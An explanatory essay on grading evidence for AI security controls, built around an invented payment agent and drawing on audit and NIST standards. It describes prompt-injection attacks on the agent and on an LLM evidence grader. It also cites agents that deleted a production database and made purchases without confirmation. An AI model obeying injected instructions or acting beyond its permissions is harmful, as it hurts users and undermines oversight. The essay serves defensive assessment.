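# Weak evidence in AI security controls: grading evidence, scoring confidence and combining the scores

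## What an assessment of AI security controls has to establish

An AI security control is a measure that should prevent, limit, detect or reverse a harm involving an AI system. Examples include a cap on the payments an AI agent can send and an alert that reaches an engineer when the agent behaves oddly. Companies, their customers and regulators assess these controls before they trust a system with money or personal data, and the result is usually a list with a status or a score beside each control. Two controls can have the same status even though the evidence for them is very different. For example, the cap and the alert may both be marked "in place" when one engineer spent a week trying to get a payment past the cap and another only copied a sentence about alerts from a supplier's brochure.

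Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, gives several definitions of *control* in its glossary. One is a "measure that is modifying risk". A broader one is any means of managing risk, including policies and organisational structures. Under the broader definition, a written policy and a server that refuses a payment are both controls, but they need quite different evidence.

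NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. On 20 October 2026, the project page still had only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. In NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), the volume on AI agents comes last of five, and NIST expected to finish the series in 2027. Anyone who assesses an agent before then has to borrow from general IT security and from financial auditing, where regulators already specify how much evidence an auditor needs before relying on a control.

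The assessment has to cover a configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls, as someone runs it. In *R-BED*, a preprint that proposes a method for assessing such systems, Srivastava (2026) points out that a model can have good benchmark scores even though reviewers treat its approval step as a formality and nobody is responsible for its monitor. Srivastava applies the method only to an invented refund agent and says that nobody has validated it, so the paper can supply useful definitions but no proof that they lead to better decisions.

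Evidence is anything an assessor can use to support a judgment about a control, such as an owner's statement, a configuration file, a log or a test result. A rollup is an overall conclusion or score based on the results for individual controls, such as "seven of eight controls fully effective". People who read only the rollup see none of the evidence, and they often decide whether the system goes live.

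### A payment agent with eight controls

In this invented example, a company runs an AI agent that reads emails from suppliers and prepares bank payments. Attackers can email the agent as easily as suppliers can. An attacker's email might include a line telling the agent to replace a supplier's account number with a new one, and the agent may treat that line as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. The company has eight controls, and each control's owner has rated its effectiveness from 0 (does not work at all) to 4 (works fully).

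| Control | Critical? | Owner's rating |
|---|---|---|
| C1: payment limit, enforced by a server outside the model | Yes | 4 |
| C2: human approval above the limit | Yes | 4 |
| C3: filter for malicious instructions in emails | No | 3 |
| C4: data access rules | No | 4 |
| C5: logging | No | 4 |
| C6: alerts on unusual payments | No | 4 |
| C7: the model provider's own security | No | 4 |
| C8: network isolation | Yes | 4 |

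A control is critical if its failure alone would allow serious harm. If the server behind C1 stops enforcing the limit, a large payment goes out without any approver seeing it. If the approvers behind C2 accept every request, the server releases the payment because it carries a valid approval. If C8 fails, the agent may reach the bank by a route that bypasses the payment server. C1 is critical even with C2 in place, because approvers only review payments that C1 holds back.

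The other classifications are more debatable. Treating C3 and C6 as non-critical assumes that the company can afford a fraudulent payment below the limit. It may not be able to afford a hundred in one day, so C1 has to limit the daily total as well as each payment. Srivastava's refund agent has both limits.

### Four meanings of "in place"

A report that C2, the human approval, is in place may mean only that the control exists, in that the payment software has an approval screen. It may also mean that the control is well designed, so that the approver sees the original invoice and the account number on file and has the authority to refuse, and the agent cannot approve its own requests. Or it may mean that the control is operating, with the finance team opening the requests and deciding on them throughout the year. The company wants to know whether the control stops the harm, which here means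 that the approver refuses a fraudulent payment that reaches the queue.

Any of the earlier answers can be true while this last one is false. For example, an approver who accepts two hundred requests in an afternoon without reading them is operating the control but blocks none of them.

Published schemes differ slightly in what they require an assessment to establish. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), an assessment should determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US public companies, requires auditors to test design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority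 operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the person performing it has that competence and authority. Auditors can usually test the design by walking through the process, talking to staff and reading documents, so a control could pass both tests without anyone having tried a fraudulent payment against it. This gap is larger in security work than in accounting because an attacker will look for the case that the designer missed.

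Srivastava's ladder for AI controls comes closer to what an assessor of the payment agent needs. Its levels are present, designed, observed and verified. A control counts as designed only if a reviewer confirms that it works outside the model's judgment, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safe. It counts as observed only if its measured effect under stated challenge conditions meets thresholds fixed in advance. A control that misses its threshold stays at "designed", however carefully the team measured it. The verified level also requires verification by an independent party, which has more to do with the strength of the evidence than with how well the control works.

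NIST's glossary defines *control effectiveness* as a measure of whether a control contributes to reducing risk. An effectiveness rating of 4 should measure the same thing, but nothing in the table guarantees that it does. The owner of C5 may have written 4 because the logs are switched on, while the owner of C1 may have written 4 because the server rejected every oversized payment she sent.

### A control can work although nobody has shown it

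A smoke alarm that nobody has tested may work perfectly, but its owner would be unwise to rely on it. Pressing the test button would give the owner some evidence of whether the alarm works, but it wouldn't improve the alarm.

C8 could be in the same position. Its isolation might block every connection from the agent's network to the outside, even if no one has ever tried to open one. The effectiveness rating is the assessor's judgment of how well the isolation works, and confidence is how far the evidence justifies relying on that rating. A good test could greatly raise confidence without any change to the firewall rules. If the test found open routes, the assessor would have high confidence in a low rating.

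A year without losses is weak evidence that a control works, though people often rely on it when they lack better evidence. Under PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors must test a control directly, because finding no errors in the accounts does not show that the controls over them work. The inference is even weaker for the payment agent, because a year without losses may only mean that no attacker has tried.

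If evidence about a control is missing, AS 2301 requires the auditor to set control risk at the maximum, the same level as for a control that is absent or broken. This seems to me a prudent rule for deciding whether to rely on a control, but missing evidence doesn't show that the control is absent or broken, so a report should keep the two situations apart.

(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As a rule about reliance this is prudent, but it is no verdict on the control, and an assessment should keep the two situations apart.")

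NIST's procedures do not always distinguish a defective control from one that could not be assessed. In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a finding of "other than satisfied" may indicate a defect, or may mean that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. Srivastava uses separate statuses, "refuted" and "unresolved", and adds that unresolved does not mean safe. Separate statuses are useful because they show whether a control needs repair (refuted) or a test (unresolved).

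### What is particular to AI

Conventional software usually does the same thing each time it runs, but an AI agent may not. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Agent S3, an agent that operates a computer using the model GPT-5, solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent in all ten. On roughly 42 per cent of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

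*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models newer than GPT-5 may therefore still have the same problem. One of the paper's measures is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes when an agent repeats a task several times. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds five times in ten scores 0. The paper also tests reworded requests, since an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan".

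Both papers measure ordinary task success, and Rabanser and colleagues leave out adversarial attacks, so applying either paper's findings to security controls is an inference. The inference is fairly small where the control itself uses a model. If C3 relies on a language model to spot malicious instructions, blocking one email is little evidence that it will block the next. If a filter catches 95 per cent of attempts, and attempts are independent, it has about a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one of twenty.

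Models and prompts also change often, so an AI agent's controls may need retesting every week. A developer can edit the agent's prompt in a minute, and a provider can update the model. Evidence from before the change describes a system that no longer runs. Under AS 2301, auditors already need new evidence when a control has changed significantly since they tested it. The UK Government Security Group's *Assessing the effectiveness of security controls* likewise tells teams to test routinely and whenever the scope of the service or the risks change.

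Finally, a safeguard may depend on the model's judgment. A prompt instruction not to make payments above the limit works only if the model follows it. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. C1 does not depend on the model's judgment, because the server rejects payments above the limit whatever the model outputs.

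Srivastava illustrates the difference with invented numbers for a refund agent. Three of 20 planted notes led the model to request a refund above the threshold. After the company added a server-side check, the attack still produced such requests, but none of 60 forced attempts ended in a refund. Srivastava reserves the term "deployment control" for mechanisms outside the model's judgment. That definition seems too narrow for an inventory, since a filter like C3 can still reduce the number of attacks that reach the server. But it is a good rule for deciding where to place the refund limit.

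### From a phrase to a claim

An assessor needs a claim, which is a checkable statement of what the control does, under which conditions and to what threshold. "Payments are reviewed" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which payments are reviewed, who reviews them, whether the review happens before the money is sent, or how many mistakes the company will tolerate.

Ross and Pillitteri show how NIST breaks a requirement into separate checks. For the rule that only certain people may hold privileged accounts, the assessor first determines whether the organisation has defined those people or roles. Without that definition, it makes no sense to check whether the accounts are restricted to them, or whether their holders must use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. Many vague controls fail at the first step because nobody has written the definition they need.

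For C2, the company might write:

> With the payment agent configured as it was on 1 October 2026 (the versions of the model, prompt, payment server and approval screen are on record), no payment above €10,000 leaves the bank before a member of the finance team approves it. When approvers have a normal workload and can see both the invoice and the supplier's account number on file, they miss at most 5 per cent of the fraudulent payments that testers place in the queue (upper 95 per cent confidence bound). The head of accounts payable owns this claim.

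The opening sentence is categorical, so a single unapproved payment refutes it. The miss rate needs a number because people make mistakes, and the PCAOB also accepts that a control can be effective without operating flawlessly. The confidence bound is roughly the highest miss rate compatible with the test result. The claim should include the workload because an approver with five requests a day may catch what an approver with two hundred misses. Srivastava gives credit for human oversight only after it has been measured with planted errors at a realistic workload. The owner is the person who has to act when the claim fails.

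Other controls need different thresholds. For C6, the time to alert matters as much as the detection rate, because an alert that arrives after the money has gone may be too late to prevent the loss.

The company has to set the threshold before the test. In Srivastava's example, testers force 25 attempts at over-limit refunds and none succeeds. The upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.7 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold, so the claim stays unresolved. A team that chose its threshold after the test could pick 15 per cent and report success from the same data without recording anything false.

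The team also needs to set the threshold before testing because it determines the size of the test. On Srivastava's figures, showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about a hundred times as many clean trials as showing one below one in ten. The threshold should be based on the loss the company can accept, which does not depend on the test result. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (Pillitteri, 2022) describes assessment procedures that organisations can align with their stated risk tolerance in this way. If the threshold turns out to be poorly chosen, the team can record a new one, with its reasons, and run a new test.

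### How reliance sets the required grade

The amount of evidence a control needs depends on what relies on it. AS 2301 requires more persuasive evidence the more an auditor relies on a control. AS 2201 bases the evidence needed on the risk that the control might not work and on the consequences if it didn't. An auditor who decides not to rely on a control can skip testing it but gets no credit for it. The company can make the same choice for C6.

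To apply the principle, an assessor needs grades of evidence. The scale here runs from E0 (none) through E1 (stated), E2 (inspected) and E3 (tested) to E4 (independently tested). It is an illustration assembled from published schemes, and nobody has validated it. In the payment example, critical controls require E3 and all others require E2. C1, C2 and C8 are critical, so each must have met a preset threshold in a test of the current configuration. For C3 to C7, an assessor need only have inspected the control or its records. The minimum is E2 because asking people about a control is never sufficient by itself, as the PCAOB holds.

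In this approach, evidence is weak if it falls below the grade that the reliance requires. Inspecting a configuration file provides adequate evidence for C5 but weak evidence for C1, even if the two files are equally clear and the same careful person reads both.

The rule is coarse because it has only two steps. C3 and C5 face the same requirement, although C3 may be the only control that can stop a malicious email from triggering a payment just under the limit. Srivastava is stricter about high-consequence claims, requiring that a control behind one have a measured effect and expecting independent verification, as some outside auditors would. An advantage of the two-step rule is that a company can apply it before any evidence arrives, when nobody yet knows which controls will look bad.

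The classification has to come early for the same reason. Srivastava bases it on the harm that could occur without counting any controls, so that a control's assumed protection cannot lower the standard of proof for that control. The classification also needs revision when the system changes. If the company raised the payment limit tenfold, a fraud below the limit could become a serious harm, and C3 might then need E3. The eight ratings in the table are statements by the controls' owners. Alone, they amount to E1, which is below the required grade for all eight controls.

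## Grading a piece of evidence

The company asks each owner for better evidence than a rating. The head of accounts payable, who owns C2, sends the approval log for September. The log lists every payment above €10,000 that the payment server released, with the name of the finance team member who approved each one.

The log helps show whether any payment left the bank without approval, which is one half of the claim for C2. It can't show how many fraudulent payments the approvers would miss, because it would look the same whether or not they read the invoices. A grade therefore describes how well a piece of evidence supports a particular claim, and the same log can get different grades for different claims.

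### Questions to ask of any evidence

A grader should ask whether the evidence is relevant to the claim, direct, independent, current, complete, and from the configuration that the claim names. Most of these questions come from financial auditing. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence must be relevant and reliable. Relevance depends partly on whether the auditor's procedure tests the control directly, and partly on timing and level of detail. Reliability depends on where the evidence comes from and how the auditor obtained it.

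Planting fraudulent payments would test C2 directly. The log is less direct evidence because it shows only that approvers clicked a button, so the assessor has to infer that they looked at the invoice first.

On independence, the PCAOB holds that evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. The assessor of C2 could therefore run the query on the payment server herself instead of accepting a spreadsheet, and ask the bank for its own list of outgoing payments. If the company forwards the bank's list, someone may have edited it first. A recent amendment to AS 1105 requires auditors to find out how the company received and stored such a file, and then test either the file for changes or the controls over its handling.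 The amendment applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

The bank's list also helps with completeness, because the server's log would omit any payment that left by another route, and that is the payment the assessor most needs to find. Selection can also hide problems. If the owner chooses which twenty approvals to send, all twenty may be perfect and the rest careless. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors project results from specifically selected items to the whole population, even when the auditors chose the items themselves.

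How recent evidence is and whether it comes from the right configuration are separate questions. The claim for C2 is about the configuration of 1 October 2026. If the company changed the approval screen that day, the September log comes from a different system, even though it is only weeks old. A test from April may still be good if nothing relevant has changed since then. A test from yesterday is of little use if the engineers ran it on a copy of the agent with a different prompt.

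Evidence that does well on one question may do badly on another. According to PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources*, the more relevant information may not be the most reliable. The approvers' own account of how they check an invoice is highly relevant to the miss rate, but they have an obvious reason to make it sound thorough. The bank's list is reliable but has no bearing on the miss rate. In such cases auditors look for additional evidence. Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so eleven more monthly logs wouldn't fill the gap left by the first, and the additional evidence has to be of a different kind.

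### Examine, interview and test

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (Pillitteri, 2022; patched November 2023) uses three assessment methods, which Ross and Pillitteri also define. To examine is to review, inspect or analyse something, such as a policy or a configuration file. To interview is to discuss it with people. To test is to exercise a mechanism or an activity under specified conditions and compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. For C8, the network isolation, an assessor could read the firewall rules, ask the network engineer about them, or try to open a connection from the agent's network to the bank.

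Each method has two attributes, depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is how much of the control the assessor looks at. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains the levels most clearly, although the cases belong to an older revision and the group that developed them has disbanded.

| Level | Depth when reading a document | Depth when watching an activity or mechanism | Coverage |
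|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Review: a high-level look for required content and obvious errors | Observe: watch whether it appears to work as intended | A representative sample |
| Focused | Study: a more in-depth reading | Inspect: watch and actively investigate | The sample plus specific items important to the objective |
| Comprehensive | Analyse: a thorough and detailed analysis | Analyse: the same, applied to what the assessor has watched | A larger sample again |

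Whether depth or coverage matters more depends on the control. Coverage comes first for C8, because a single bad firewall rule is enough to open a route to the bank, and an assessor who analyses only a handful of rules in depth could miss it. For C2, where every approval follows the same procedure, it may be more useful to examine a few approvals closely.

Depth matters in testing too. The unofficial notes *800-53a*, which appear to reproduce NIST's text, describe comprehensive testing as testing with substantial knowledge of the control's internal structure, including its source code. A tester who has read the payment server's code might notice that it checks the limit before converting currencies, and so test it with a payment in yen.

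NIST SP 800-53A lets the assessor choose the methods and sets no minimum number. According to the document, the quality of the results depends on the reasons for that choice. When NIST announced the draft in 2021, it warned that control assessments are "not about checklists". This flexibility makes sense for a catalogue that covers everything from door locks to encryption. But a customer who learns only that a control was assessed under SP 800-53A doesn't know whether anyone tested it.

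Auditors have a firmer ranking. The PCAOB's AS 2201 lists tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. In re-performance, the auditor carries out the control independently. For C2, the assessor would decide on a set of payment requests herself and compare her decisions with the approvers'. According to AS 1105, observation covers only the moment at which the auditor watches, and people may behave differently when watched. For C2, an approver would probably open every invoice while the assessor was watching.

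Under AS 2201, tests over a longer period also provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one, and tests close to the date of the assessment provide more than tests early in the year. These two preferences can conflict. If an agent's prompt changes weekly, a long test period covers several configurations, and the assessor has to decide which changes matter to the control. A new prompt may change what C3 lets through if the filter uses the agent's own model, but it shouldn't affect a limit that a separate server enforces.

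### SOC 2 reports

The company usually can't test C7, the model provider's own security. The provider is more likely to send a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on the provider's controls. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards for these reports.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor covers the design of the controls and whether the provider had put them into operation on a specified date. A Type 2 report adds tests of whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the tests and their results. Deloitte's *Providing assurance through SOC reports* gives that period as 6 to 12 months and notes that most organisations get a Type 1 report only in their first year of SOC reporting. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written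 statement on the US Department of Labor's website, says that a Type 2 opinion covers both design and operation.

An assessor can learn a good deal from a report's title page. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the design of the security controls on one of its platforms as of 1 August 2025. It can't support a claim that those controls worked through the following autumn. ATPI's Type 2 report (2025) covers only three months, December 2024 to February 2025, half the shortest period Deloitte mentions. A customer who relied on it alone in October 2026 would have no evidence for the previous nineteen months.

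The tests in a Type 2 report also may not include any attack on the controls, since the auditor may only have read tickets and settings. The company has to read the descriptions of the tests that matter to it and check that the report covers the service its agent calls. A report on the provider's consumer chatbot may have little to do with the interface the payment agent uses.

The auditor's independence may also need checking. AICPA & CIMA's *System and Organization Controls* points accountants to ethics guidance for firms that have business arrangements with SOC 2 tool providers. An auditor who depends on such a vendor for clients may not be fully independent.

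### Srivastava's two scales

Srivastava's R-BED preprint of November 2026 has a ladder for the control and a separate scale for the people who produce the evidence. The ladder runs from L0 (present) through L1 (designed) and L2 (observed) to L3 (verified). The levels are cumulative, so a control doesn't reach L2 if a team measures its effect without a review of its design.

The independence scale has four levels:

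- I0: the team that builds or operates the system assesses itself.
- I1: a separate team in the same reporting line produces the evidence.
- I2: an independent function inside the organisation, with its own reporting line, produces it.
- I3: an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome produces it.

A team that measures its own control can reach L2 at most, because L3 requires verification at I2 or I3. If the payment team tests C1 and the server passes, the control is at L2 with evidence at I0. If the internal audit department then verifies that evidence, C1 reaches L3. If an outside consultant only reviews the design, the control is at L1 with evidence at I3. On a single scale, the consultant's independence might make this design review look like a test.

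I3 is harder to reach than it sounds. A security firm that hopes for another contract arguably depends commercially on the outcome, and so does an auditor whom the provider pays. I would not read the definition so strictly that it excludes every paid tester, but the assessor should record who paid.

(Correction: the last sentence above is out of place. It should read: "Read strictly, the definition would exclude almost every paid tester, so an assessor should at least record who paid.")

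Like the rest of R-BED, both scales are unvalidated. Srivastava lists hypotheses for future studies, including that reviewers agree on a claim's status more often than they would by chance, and that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses. Nobody has run those studies. Outsiders would probably find some failures that the builders had missed, but we don't know how much their independence adds for AI controls.

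### The E0 to E4 scale

The scale in the table below takes its rough order from the PCAOB's ranking, its idea of a test from NIST, and its preset thresholds and independent top grade from Srivastava. It is an illustration and has not been validated either. All the examples concern C1, the payment limit.

| Grade | What the assessor has | Example for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| E0: none | Nothing that bears on the claim | A tick in a spreadsheet that nobody can trace to a person or a document |
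| E1: stated | A spoken or written statement that the control works | The owner's rating of 4, or a policy that forbids payments above the limit |
| E2: inspected | A direct look at the control or its records | The assessor reads the limit in the live server's settings and finds rejected payments in its log |
| E3: tested | Results from exercising the control in its current configuration, against a threshold fixed beforehand | The payment team sends oversized payments, split payments and payments in other currencies to the server |
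| E4: independently tested | The same, with a tester or verifier separate from those who build or run the system | Internal audit or an outside firm designs and runs its own attempts |

People are most likely to dispute the E1 grade for a policy, because both NIST and the PCAOB would count reading one as examination or inspection. But a policy only states that the control should work, while the server's settings are part of the control itself. A screenshot of the settings falls between the two, and its value depends on who took it and when.

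The word "test" causes a larger disagreement. NIST uses it to mean exercising something, while the PCAOB also accepts an inspection of records as a test of a control. The grade of a SOC 2 Type 2 report therefore depends on what the auditor did. If the auditor tried to use a revoked account and the provider's system refused it, the result may qualify as E4 for a claim about revoked accounts. If the auditor only read the list of revoked accounts, the report is E2 evidence for that claim. A Type 1 report is E2 at most for a claim that a control works, even though an outsider wrote it.

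The published schemes also differ in how they treat attacks. According to *800-53a*, a penetration test, in which assessors simulate an attacker, can be viewed as a way to find weaknesses and estimate the effort a break-in would take, rather than to verify security features. Srivastava accepts adversarial attempts as evidence of effectiveness if the team set the threshold beforehand. The two positions can be reconciled. A hired attacker who finds nothing in two weeks has shown that certain attempts failed at a certain level of effort. Without a claim and a threshold, nobody can tell whether that effort was enough, so the result does not reach E3.

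The two scales also differ in how they grade a failed test. On Srivastava's ladder, a control that misses its threshold stays at L1, whereas on the E scale, a well-run test in which oversized payments went through is E3 evidence that C1 deserves a low effectiveness rating. C1 would not then count as a tested control, since that term is only for controls that met their threshold. Combining the strength of the evidence and the effectiveness of the control into one low score would hide that the company knows what is wrong.

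The E scale also loses information about depth, coverage and independence. A glance at one firewall rule and a week's analysis of all of them are both E2, so the assessor should record depth and coverage beside the grade. Independence affects the grade only at the top of the scale, so an outsider's inspection and the owner's inspection also get the same grade. Recording Srivastava's I level next to an E2 would solve this with little extra work. Adding more grades would too, but assessors would probably disagree about them more often.

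### Why a test outweighs a document

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a test gets a higher grade than a policy. Suppose an assessor thinks a control is as likely to work as not. Suppose also that 95 per cent of firms where such a control works have a written policy about it, as do 80 per cent of firms where it doesn't.

Of 200 firms, 100 have a working control and 100 do not. The policy is in place at 95 of the firms with a working control and 80 of the others. If an assessor finds the policy at one of these firms, the probability that its control works rises from 50 per cent to 54 per cent (95 out of 175), so she has learned almost nothing.

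Suppose an evaluator runs ten independent trials on a control that is equally likely to be working or defective. A working control fails 1 per cent of trials and a defective one fails 20 per cent. A working control therefore passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, and a defective one with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Ten clean trials raise the probability that the control works from 50 per cent to 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.107), or about 89 per cent.

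The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the control works than if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.2 for the policy (0.95 / 0.80) and about 8.4 for the ten trials. A policy is weak evidence that a control works because firms write policies whether or not their controls work.

An assessor would need more than twelve such documents, all independent of one another, to match the ten trials. In practice they won't be independent. One compliance officer may have written them all from the same template, and then the twelfth adds nothing to the first. This is the reasoning behind the PCAOB's rule that more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality.

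On the same numbers, a missing policy lowers the probability that the control works from 50 to 20 per cent, because only 5 per cent of firms with a working control lack the policy, against 20 per cent of the others. An assessor is therefore right to ask for the document and to worry if it doesn't exist, though its existence should reassure her only slightly.

One failure in the ten trials would lower the probability to about 25 per cent. The asymmetry fits the PCAOB's note in AS 2201 that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is.

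The advantage of the test depends on the assumed failure rates. If a defective control fails in only 5 per cent of trials, ten clean trials raise the probability that the control works to about 60 per cent, which is not much better than the policy. More trials would help, and so would inputs on which a defective control is likely to fail. But sending the payment server the same oversized payment ten times is in effect one trial, because the server will treat every copy alike.

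Some documents are also stronger evidence than most tests. If the assessor reads the firewall's settings and finds a rule that permits all traffic to the bank, she can be nearly certain that C8 doesn't work, even if a few earlier connection attempts failed. The E scale ranks kinds of evidence by what they can usually show, so a grader still has to look at what the evidence contains.

### When the document is part of the control

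People who run governance programmes may object that this ranking is unfair to them, because some controls consist largely of documents. C2, for example, depends on a written rule naming the people who may approve payments above €10,000. Without it, the payment server has no list of approvers to enforce, and nobody can say whether an approval was valid. It seems odd to grade such a document as weak evidence about a control when it is part of that control.

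The objection is correct when the claim is only about what a document says. For example, an assessor can confirm that a current rule exists and names the approvers by reading it. This is direct inspection, so the evidence is E2, and a test would probably add nothing. The same is true of a claim that a contract clause obliges the model provider to report security incidents.

But companies usually want such a rule so that only the named people can approve payments and those people refuse fraudulent ones. For these two claims, the rule is only a statement of intent. An assessor could test the first by submitting an approval from an employee who isn't on the list, and the second by planting fraudulent payments. C2 is critical, so the company needs those tests. The best approach is to split a governance control into separate claims and grade the evidence for each, so that a good document gets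 full credit for what it establishes.

Signatures need care because they look like evidence that somebody did the work. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US auditors' organisation, says that confirming a review was signed off gives little or no evidence by itself of whether the review is effective. Auditors typically look at how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and at what they concluded. For a risk committee that approved the payment agent, an assessor could look for a question the committee asked, the answer it received, and a change it made as a result.

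Governance activities are also easier to test than the objection implies. The examples of testing in *800-53a* include exercising a contingency plan and testing an organisation's ability to respond to incidents. A company whose policy lets the head of finance suspend the agent could ring her on a Sunday and time how long the suspension takes.

An assessor can also err by relying too heavily on documents. The PCAOB accepts in AS 2201 that some controls, such as management's philosophy and operating style, may leave no documents, and that smaller companies may keep less formal ones. In those cases, auditors can combine inquiry with observation, less formal documents or re-performance. A three-person finance team may check every invoice carefully and write nothing down. If the assessor accepts only paperwork, that team will score worse than a large department with excellent forms but inattentive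 approvers.

### Agreement between graders

Two competent people may grade the same evidence differently. One gives the September log E2 because it records the control's operation. The other gives it E1 because the owner exported it and nobody checked the export. Until graders apply the scale in the same way, two controls may get different grades only because different people graded them.

The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but this can flatter them. If most of the evidence is weak, two people who assign low grades almost automatically will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

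κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned grades at random in the proportions that grader actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two assessors sort 100 pieces of evidence into "E3 or better" and "below E3". They agree that 80 items are below E3 and that 6 are E3 or better. They disagree on the other 14, with seven disagreements in each direction. They therefore agree on 86 per cent of the items, but because each of them put 87 per cent below E3, chance alone would produce agreement on about 77 per cent (0.87² + 0.13²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.38. Most of their agreement comes from easy cases, and they differ on the strong evidence, which the company will rely on for its critical controls.

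When all five grades are in use, a disagreement between E1 and E4 is worse than one between E2 and E3, and weighted kappa counts it more heavily. A low kappa often has a simple cause, such as an unclear rule about whether a policy is E1 or E2. Graders can find these causes by grading separately and then comparing their reasons. If they discuss each item before grading it, kappa will rise even though the rules are no clearer.

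A high kappa shows that the graders agree, but they may all be wrong. For example, if two assessors learned from the same manual that every signed review counts as a test, they will agree on the wrong grade. To check for this, the company could include some items whose correct grade is known, such as a test report from an old configuration with the date in small print, and see which graders notice that the report is out of date.

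### Language models as graders

A company with hundreds of controls may want to use a language model to grade the evidence. Models reportedly tend to accept weak evidence when grading, for example by treating a confidently worded policy as if it showed that the control works. The evidence for this tendency is only a statement, E1 on the scale here, and the size of the effect presumably varies with the model and its instructions. A plausible reason for the tendency is that the model reads fluent text about the control, but a test that was never done leaves no text for it to notice.

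The company can check its own model against human graders, but it should not rely on kappa alone. Suppose experienced assessors grade 87 of 100 items below E3 and 13 at E3 or better. The model grades all 13 strong items at E3 or better, but does the same with 14 of the weak ones. It agrees with the assessors on 86 per cent of the items, the same rate as the two people in the earlier example. Kappa is 0.58, higher than theirs, even though all 14 of the model's errors accept weak evidence. The company should therefore also check the share of weak items that the model accepted, which here is 14 of 87, or 16 per cent. If those items concern critical controls, that rate may be too high for the model to grade alone.

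The company could make such errors easier to catch by instructing the model to quote the passage that records the test, the configuration, the threshold and the date the team fixed the threshold. If the model can't find all four, it must grade the item below E3. A person can then check the quotations for every item the model graded E3 or higher, which is much less work than regrading everything. This would catch most false promotions, but only if the person checks the quotations against the original file, since a model can also misquote.

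A grader that reads files from control owners is also exposed to prompt injection, such as an instruction in a file to award the highest grade. A model from the same provider as the agent's model is not a very independent grader. Srivastava warns that controls that share code, data or vendors can fail together. If the same model runs the filter in C3 and grades the evidence for it, a trick that gets past the filter may also get past the grader.

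## Testing a control and reading the result

Evidence reaches E3 only if somebody tests the control and compares the result with a threshold fixed beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends a similar procedure for developers of advanced AI models. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers they have to stop, and lists the safeguards it plans to use. It then gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and this plan are sufficient. The Institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

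The guidance is about people who misuse AI models, but the first step also applies to the payment agent. A test of C1, the payment limit, could assume an attacker who can email the agent but can't log in to the payment server. If the company also worries about someone who has the administrator's password, it needs a separate claim and test.

### Forcing the failure

Emailing malicious instructions to the agent and seeing whether a large payment goes out is a poor test of the limit in C1, because the model may not act on most of the emails, and then the server has nothing to refuse. In Srivastava's refund agent, 3 of 20 planted notes worked. At that rate, 60 emails would produce about nine oversized requests. If no payment went out, the tester might report 60 clean trials when the server had received only about nine requests it should refuse. A server that let a quarter of such requests through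 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of stopping all nine.

The tester should therefore assume that an attacker has already fooled the model, and send the oversized payment to the server herself using the agent's credentials. This way, every trial tests the limit.

Srivastava separates the probability that the agent fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm once the controls have acted, for the same reason. In an invented example, the agent fails in 4 per cent of sessions. A server-side limit cuts the share of those failures that cause harm from 80 per cent to 1 per cent. Harmful sessions fall from 32 to 0.4 per thousand, although the agent fails as often as before.

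Before counting anything, the tester should switch the limit off in a test copy and send some of the same requests, which should then reach the simulated bank. If they don't, something other than the limit is stopping them. For example, the agent's credentials may have expired, in which case the server would reject every payment and C1 would appear to work perfectly.

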